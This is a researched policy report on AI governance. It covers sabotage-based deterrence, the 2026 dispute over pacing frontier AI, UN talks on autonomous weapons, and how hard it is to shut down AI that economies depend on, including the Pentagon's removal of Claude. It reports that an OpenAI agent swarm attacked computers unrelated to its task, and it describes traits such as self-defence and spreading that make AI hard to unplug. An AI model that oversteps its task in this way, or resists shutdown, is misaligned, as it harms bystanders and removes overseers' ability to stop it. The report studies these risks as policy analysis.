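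*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They are not very encouraging, because the threat of sabotage didn't persuade any of these governments to stop. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, Iran lost time but carried on, and Germany was not close to a bomb. None of the three could retaliate with a nuclear strike on the attacker's cities, whereas both the United States and China could.

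*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also stresses that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Seeing enough is difficult because nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Rendall and colleagues also describe current measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A government could therefore attack a rival for no good reason or act too late to achieve anything. An ordinary fire in a data centre might also look like an attack.

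Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual sabotage has an advantage over an open race because it slows both sides down. But they warn that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving only the threat of a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory. They consider that threat dangerously unstable. Protecting data centres against hackers is sensible in itself, but it could therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

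Even if MAIM worked, it would apply only to projects that need a few large, vulnerable sites, not to small drones, which armies can assemble in workshops all over a country.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

The argument about rivals became front-page news in September 2026. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI models. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of agents from his competitor OpenAI had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

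Amodei proposed three steps rather than a halt. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, then limits on the pace agreed among democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But Amodei also wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips and, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

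The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him within two days, but President Trump refused. He wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. He also said that the government already had great power over the companies. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*, quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

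Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Chinese researchers complained that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment, and one pointed out that his company competes with Chinese open-weight models. These objections were mainly to the chip restrictions, so they don't show whether China would welcome or match an American slowdown.

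The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in the "subversion" case of Roussel and colleagues' model because he expects the country that is behind to keep racing. It argues that chip controls won't solve this, since the race ends only when China takes the danger more seriously. That is too strong, because the capability gap also matters in the model, and the temptation to race is greatest when two states are nearly level. Chip controls could widen the gap and make a Chinese attempt to overtake look hopeless. But they may also convince Beijing that losing to the United States would be very costly, which is a reason to race harder. Trump's claim that the winner takes everything gives both countries the same reason.

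It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and they worry that American policy will provoke it into trying. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. A company's plan is weak evidence of what the government wants, but rivals have to prepare for the possibility that China is racing as well as the possibility that it isn't.

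In mid-September, Garekar (2026) considered global cooperation unlikely before a major incident, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Later that month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but this falls far short of a joint slowdown. Trump's opposition to a slowdown isn't simply a response to voters. In an early October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

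At the end of November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed the main training of its next top model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Smaller research projects continued, so the real delay is shorter. In a prisoner's dilemma, this only gives competitors time to catch up. It could be a useful signal in an assurance game, but a weak one, because a six-week delay does a leading company little harm and the Chinese government can't easily check what Anthropic does in the meantime.

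Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. If he would not, even a Chinese pause fully verified by inspectors would not change his mind.

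## What have states agreed?

Apart from the old rules on mines and torpedoes, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have issued several joint texts on military AI since 2023, but none is legally binding or lets one state inspect another's weapons. Most of the drafting has taken place under the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons.

### Three years of drafting

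The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, which helps keep the military powers in the talks but also lets any one party block a new protocol.

The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write a set of "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of an agreement that might or might not be a treaty. The experts met for 30 days in all, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

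### Which weapons the text covers

The experts' description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A few hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of this description, according to a UN transcript. Under that understanding, a weapon is covered if it "is capable of" working this way, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

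This helps with drones that can either wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on a setting. Such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon in both modes, so investigators would not have to prove which mode it was in when it was used. They would still have to find out what its software can do.

In den Bosch also distinguished between sending a weapon against a particular formation that planners have identified and sending it against a category, such as tanks, within which it finds the targets itself. A weapon used in the second way is covered. The Pentagon has not made clear whether drones launched against a tank formation may search for individual tanks after the formation scatters. Under In den Bosch's interpretation, drones that can do so would probably count as autonomous weapons, even if their operators meant to attack a particular formation.

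Türkiye, a major drone exporter, put on record that this description doesn't restrict how states may define such weapons in future.

### What the text requires of people

In den Bosch summarised the rest the following week at a preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States must exercise "control and human judgment" so that their use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. They should take measures against risks at various stages of a weapon's life. The weapon's likely effects in different circumstances must be understandable. Other paragraphs cover responsibility and accountability.

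In den Bosch did not mention a duty to be able to stop a weapon after launch, though one of the detailed measures may help with this. The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

But "control" in this text doesn't have to mean that somebody can intervene. Italy's delegate said people can exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said the text should not be read to require constant direct control in every phase of use. On that view, a commander who sets a time limit and an area before launch has exercised control, even if nobody can call the drone back.

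Such limits only work if the weapon can't change them. France's delegate said the report lacks, among other things, limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Without that rule, a state could accept the whole text and still field a drone whose software is allowed to extend its own search.

### What the experts cut

Much of the text was cut in the last two days. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September In den Bosch removed a paragraph because the delegations couldn't agree on a verb. Some rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while In den Bosch thought "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Switzerland warned the same day that any further deletion would put the whole package at risk.

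More cuts followed anyway. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. According to Brazil, every earlier draft had referred to the reliability, predictability and traceability of autonomous weapons, but the final one does not. Brazil also regretted that the text did not recognise that weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit are already prohibited.

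Two of these losses matter for shutdown. A commander can't set sensible limits on time and area for a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct what a weapon did and who was responsible, which is very hard with a drone that sends no video and keeps no log. Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, but inspectors would need at least the code to check what a drone can do.

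In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) asked that any future treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a petrol station becomes a lawful target only through the way an army uses it, which a drone's camera can't show. The restriction would have ruled out the Russian attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if the station had been supplying Ukrainian troops.

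### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly is a better guide to how many governments want binding rules, because it can pass a resolution even when a few members object. Its resolutions don't bind anyone, though. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

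The majority has been about this large for years. A resolution in December 2024 received 166 votes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed with 164. But the 2024 resolution only arranged consultations, while in the October vote almost the same number of states backed a stronger demand.

The opposition has changed more. In the first such vote, in 2023, Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against and China abstained, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour and later joined the opponents, but it had never wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that American opposition was a main reason why the 2024 resolution did not order negotiations. In October 2026, neither India nor China was among the opponents.

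### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. By September, more than 70 states had supported the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had done so. Seven of the parties (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations.

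Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028. According to A News, they are to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and then recommend its legal form.

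Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that "develop" replaced it. Under the mandate they adopted, states can finish the work in 2028 with only voluntary guidelines, whereas a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have made a binding text the goal.

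Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, all 128 parties have agreed to write an instrument rather than a list of its possible elements. But Russia and the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as they could in 2026, and that has always been a bigger obstacle to a treaty than a shortage of drafting time.

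Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention and its existing protocols. A future protocol would probably depend on such reviews, since the CCW has no inspectors.

### Why Russia and the United States object

Russia told the September meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. That may be true of some of them, because a more accurate weapon needs fewer attacks, but it would justify a rule allowing only accurate weapons rather than an absence of rules.

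More importantly, Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. If each state defines control for itself, other states cannot show that a weapon lacks it. Russia could say that the crew controlled a drone by programming it to fly to a petrol station.

LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits in November by dragging out the talks. The United States was more constructive in tone. In September its delegate praised the experts' progress on control and human judgement and asked for more meetings, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. He also wanted more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. The second question needs an answer because a software update could turn a drone with terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon.

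But more time also suits a country that is buying these weapons. The United States opposed binding rules in November, according to Yeni Şafak's account of Swiss reporting.

Some smaller military powers share parts of this view. India said states live in "different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye said the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

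### Why others want a treaty

More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, as reported by A News. Their main reply to Russia is that existing law leaves too much undefined. For example, it forbids indiscriminate attacks but doesn't specify how many minutes a drone may search without contact. A protocol could set a time limit, as the amended mines protocol did for scattered mines. Austria argued in September that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

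Ahead of the conference, Human Rights Watch and its partner organisations also urged governments to act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. The Second World War supports acting early, since navies came to depend on submarines that couldn't follow the rules, and then dropped the rules.

LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one, although Ukraine has tested autonomous drones in Crimea and its former defence minister wants to build them first and dictate the rules afterwards. A protocol would hardly put Ukraine at a disadvantage, because it would need Russia's consent and Ukraine would get a Russian promise in return for its own. Ukraine might view a treaty without Russia differently.

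Governments could negotiate such a treaty in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later.

Singapore made the best case against this in September, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines offers some evidence for both sides. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW, more than 160 joined, and open trade in these mines practically ended. The treaty changed what most countries did for decades, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they did not want to face Russia without mines.

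### China's five traits

China's position is between those of the two camps. In April 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. That same month it submitted a paper that defined these weapons so narrowly that few would fall under the ban. Under this definition, a weapon must have at least five traits. The table checks for these traits in the Russian Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, using Ukrainian investigators' description of the drone.

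| Trait | China's description, in brief | The Molniya |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable, since people chose the petrol station |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Apparently yes, since it had no antenna |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Probably not, since its code listed types of target |
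| Evolution | It learns by itself and goes beyond what people expected | No sign of this |

A weapon would be banned only if it had all five traits, so the Molniya would remain legal. It would probably remain legal even if it chose its targets from everything in a city, because it doesn't learn in flight.

The third trait creates a loophole for any weapon with a stop function. A swarm with a receiver for an abort command falls outside the definition because somebody can in principle terminate it, even if the command might not get through. If jamming blocked the command, that swarm would be just as dangerous to bystanders as one without a receiver, but only the one without a receiver could be banned. The trait does at least give designers a reason to add a stop function, which the summary of the experts' text does not.

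In 2022 China submitted another paper, which kept the five traits for "unacceptable" weapons and added a category of "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. This standard is stricter about stopping weapons than the Pentagon's directive. But many weapons fit neither category. The Molniya lacks some of the traits of an unacceptable weapon, and nobody could suspend it in flight, so it isn't acceptable either. The paper leaves unclear what states should do about such weapons.

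China probably still holds this view. In September 2026 it joined the consensus on the experts' much broader description, under which a weapon counts as autonomous whether or not it can learn or be stopped. That description only sets out which weapons the talks are about, so China can accept it and still argue that a ban should cover only weapons with all five traits. In its short statement at the September preparatory meeting, China mentioned neither the traits nor a ban. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Since the PLA is working on swarms, a narrow definition lets China support a ban in principle without giving up much.

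### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. The statement covers only those two countries and that decision. It contains no way to check compliance and, as a political statement, doesn't bind either leader's successors.

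It also leaves out much of what comes before the decision, such as software-generated warnings. A year later the General Assembly tried to go further, demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against.

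Their votes don't prove that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to launch them, which is close to what the resolution demanded. They may have disliked its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or other countries setting rules for their command systems. Russia has not joined them in a comparable promise. Its partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, would be harder to reconcile with human oversight of every part than with the words Biden and Xi used.

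### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the only one of these texts known to contain a direct call for a way to switch systems off. The United States published the final version in November 2023. It lists safeguards that states should build into military AI, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Nearly 60 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not. It provides for meetings among its supporters but not for inspections.

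This wording in the declaration is based on the Pentagon's own principle and, like it, helps more with withdrawing a system than with stopping a weapon in flight. An early version, from February 2023, also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in 2023. They show support among the largest powers shrinking:

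- In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states backed a general "call to action", including the United States and China.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 backed a more detailed "blueprint". The United States was among them and China was not.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a declaration of 20 principles. Both the United States and China declined.

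Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed voluntary principles in A Coruña on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Governments share information about their oversight only as far as they think national security allows. Clear chains of command would at least establish who may order a system taken out of service.

The later texts were more specific, which may explain part of the decline. Critics can hold a government to a list of principles more easily than to a general endorsement of "responsible" AI. The Biden administration had supported both earlier texts, and the American refusal also fits the Trump administration's wider dislike of international rules on AI.

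### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which none of the declarations tries to establish. If a Chinese drone swarm crossed a boundary by mistake, or an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers, one government could tell the other that it had not ordered the attack and was trying to stop it. The other might then hold back from retaliating.

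That would be useful even between governments that distrust each other, because both lose if they fight over an accident. But a channel doesn't oblige either side to have a working stop command, and the government that gets the call can't check whether the explanation is true, so an attacker could claim that a deliberate strike was a malfunction.

The agreement also did not bring the United States closer to accepting binding limits. Two months later in Geneva, the United States still opposed a mandate to negotiate them.

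Earlier communication links between the United States and China have failed when they were needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over a secure line, but China declined the call.

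## Can AI be switched off once an economy depends on it?

The United States and China could agree that an AI model was dangerous and still hesitate to switch it off, because their own hospitals, banks and armies were using it. People who say that AI has no single plug often mean this, but they tend to treat several obstacles as one. Engineers build large services to keep running when parts fail. Workers forget how to do jobs that software does for them. Other services come to rely on the model, its owner earns money from it, and the people who want to stop it may lack the authority.

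### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. His answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make any system hard to shut down. The system may gain power too fast for people to react, or do harm they don't notice. It may be robust, meaning it survives losing some of its parts. Other things people value may depend on it. It may be able to defend itself, and it may spread.

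Wiener had already written about speed and unnoticed harm in 1960. Sourbut thinks self-defence and spreading are more likely to come with later, more capable AI. But developers already have commercial reasons to make their services robust and to make customers depend on them, so robustness and dependence matter most today.

Robustness is the easier problem to deal with. Suppose a company runs a model in three data centres, each of which is down 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together only a millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Software sends users' requests to whichever sites still work, so cutting the power to one building would achieve almost nothing. But the company can stop accepting requests at all three. Redundancy therefore mostly hinders outsiders, such as a saboteur or a government whose orders the company ignores. It becomes a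 bigger problem when customers have set up their software to switch to a competitor's model if their usual one fails, because shutting down one model then sends the work to another.

Economic dependence is a harder problem, because everyone who would suffer from a shutdown has a reason to oppose it. Sourbut expected early resistance to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from economics. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and some users protested as if they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The episode supports Sourbut's view, because few people's livelihoods can have depended on the model and its replacement was already available.

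### When does a shutdown pay?

Suppose a shutdown causes a loss of C and prevents a disaster that would cause a loss of H. If the disaster has probability p, leaving the AI running causes an average loss of p × H. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if p × H is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C ÷ H.

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a shutdown would cost $10 billion, the shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 per cent. If growing dependence on AI raises the cost of a shutdown to $300 billion, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. Evidence of a 10 per cent risk would justify a shutdown at the lower cost but not at the higher one, even though the AI is equally dangerous in both cases.

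These thresholds assume that the shutdown is certain to prevent the disaster. If it has only an even chance of doing so, perhaps because copies are running elsewhere, the thresholds double to 2 and 60 per cent.

The rule also requires a tolerance for false alarms that few governments have. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion and one alarm in 50 warns of a real trillion-dollar disaster. Shutting down every time is then the right policy, since 50 shutdowns cost $500 billion and prevent one disaster on average. But there is an 82 per cent chance that the first ten alarms are all false, and a government that had spent $100 billion responding to them might well ignore the eleventh.

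The rule is least useful for the worst disasters. If H is the extinction of humanity, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any cost, and the argument is then about whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Accidental outages give some idea of how large C might be. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. The software runs in the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, the whole computer crashed too, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But these included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

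CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did little for computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete a file by hand. By 25 July, six days after the crash, about 97 per cent were back online, according to CrowdStrike. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

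At that price, a deliberate shutdown would be worthwhile if it prevented a trillion-dollar disaster that had more than about a half per cent chance of happening. The true cost of the outage was higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller companies, most public services and the rest of the world. But a planned shutdown could also cost less than a crash of the same size, because the operator could warn its customers and their computers would still start.

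Preparation made a large difference. Most US airlines recovered within a few days, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the disruption. Delta put its loss at about $500 million. Much of the cost of a shutdown may therefore come from a slow restart, and companies can prepare to restart faster.

### Restoring power by hand

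On 23 December 2015, hackers took over computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Operators watched as the hackers moved their cursors and disconnected one substation after another. About 225,000 customers lost power.

The companies sent crews to reconnect the substations by hand, and the power was back within one to six hours. The hackers had also wiped computers and disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the substations remotely, so parts of the network ran without full automation for months. The companies could still deliver electricity despite losing much of their software, because the equipment had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

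Much of the work that AI does has no manual control of this kind. Suppose a bank's software checks 10 million payments a day for fraud. If a person needs one minute per payment, checking them all by hand would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. The bank could instead check only the riskiest 1 per cent with about 210 people and accept more fraud. When people take over from AI, they can usually do only part of the work, so somebody has to decide beforehand what to leave undone.

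People also have to keep the skills to work without AI. Researchers led by Krzysztof Budzyń studied this in 2025 at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 per cent of examinations. Once they were used to it, they found one in only 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop took only months.

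Skills can also decline before AI takes over a task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A company that expects to automate a job has less reason to train people for it, and people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled workers gives companies another reason to automate.

### How dependent are hospitals and banks?

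In 2024, 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic patient records, up from 66 per cent a year earlier, according to the US health department. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority the same year, 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used AI. Both figures are two years old and probably too low by now.

An organisation can use AI without depending on it. The financial firms rated only 16 per cent of their AI uses as highly important, and only 2 per cent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A hospital that loses a model for predicting missed appointments can still treat patients. In 2024, switching off AI in these two sectors would probably have been expensive but rarely deadly. The number of hours or days each hospital or bank could work without AI would be a better figure for estimating C today.

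Many of these firms also share suppliers. The three largest suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the outside model providers that the financial firms named. This concentration makes a shutdown easier to order, because fewer companies have to act, but it also means that more customers lose service at once.

### Why stock exchanges can stop

Stock exchanges show that a society can stop an important automated system and start it again. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. If it falls 20 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day. The index hit the 7 per cent limit on four days in March 2020, and each time trading stopped and resumed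 as planned.

Regulators and exchanges choose the limits that trigger a trading halt in calm times, so no official has to make an unpopular decision during a panic. The halt applies to all traders, so none of them loses business to a competitor by obeying it. A 15-minute halt also does the economy little harm. A shutdown of AI would have few of these advantages. No agreed index measures how dangerous an AI model is, its users don't all trade through one exchange, and a hospital may need its software during even a 15-minute shutdown.

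A badly designed circuit breaker can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. As prices approached the limit, investors apparently rushed to sell while they still could. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days in force. A public threshold for switching off an AI service could likewise encourage users to hurry through risky jobs before the service stopped.

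### The Pentagon's order to drop Claude

The best recent test of removing AI from an organisation that relies on it began with a dispute about autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic then dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake would be.

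In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, though he had warned that he would then designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at once but gives the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. Hegseth sets the same limit, which would end on 27 August |
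| Early March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a memo gives its units 180 days, until 2 September |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks the orders but leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation under another law |
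| 5 October | The Pentagon says it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |

The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Pentagon probably reworded it because of the injunction a week earlier. Hegseth had also forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts.

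Civilian agencies acted much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Acting this quickly caused problems. The health department announced that it would disable Claude but on 2 March was still telling staff to find out what depended on it. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons laboratories told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

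### Why removal took seven months

The Pentagon needed 220 days from Hegseth's order to its announcement. It had no trouble finding another supplier, as OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work on 11 September.

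One reason was that Claude was part of other software, including the Maven Smart System. "These things are not just plug and play," Lauren Kahn, who also led the West Point study of human judgement, told the BBC in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline. CBS News reported that the removal memo also covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

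Contractors had trouble even finding where they used Claude. Breaking Defense explains that software companies build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that a program sends some of its work to Anthropic. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April memo into its own order of less than a page.

The other reason was the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked the day after Hegseth's announcement. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) had reported in March that the Pentagon's chief information officer could exempt mission-critical work from the deadline. Trump had also threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out.

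Seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how fast an army could drop an AI model in an emergency. The Pentagon could probably have cut off most access within days, as the Treasury did, if it had been willing to lose what Claude was doing. Removing Claude while keeping the work going took seven months. The president also had the authority to order the removal and clearly wanted to use it, so two of the usual obstacles were missing. Even so, the Pentagon only replaced one company's AI with another's, and was no less dependent on AI afterward.

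### What the courts decided

The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The procurement law that Hegseth cited concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one.

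The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a law that covers risks from "any person". The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the question under that law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

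The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, while other agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

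It is slightly unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped completely. On 20 November Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, answered a question about current use with "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the statement of 5 October, though he was speaking off the cuff on television.

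### Who could have switched Claude off?

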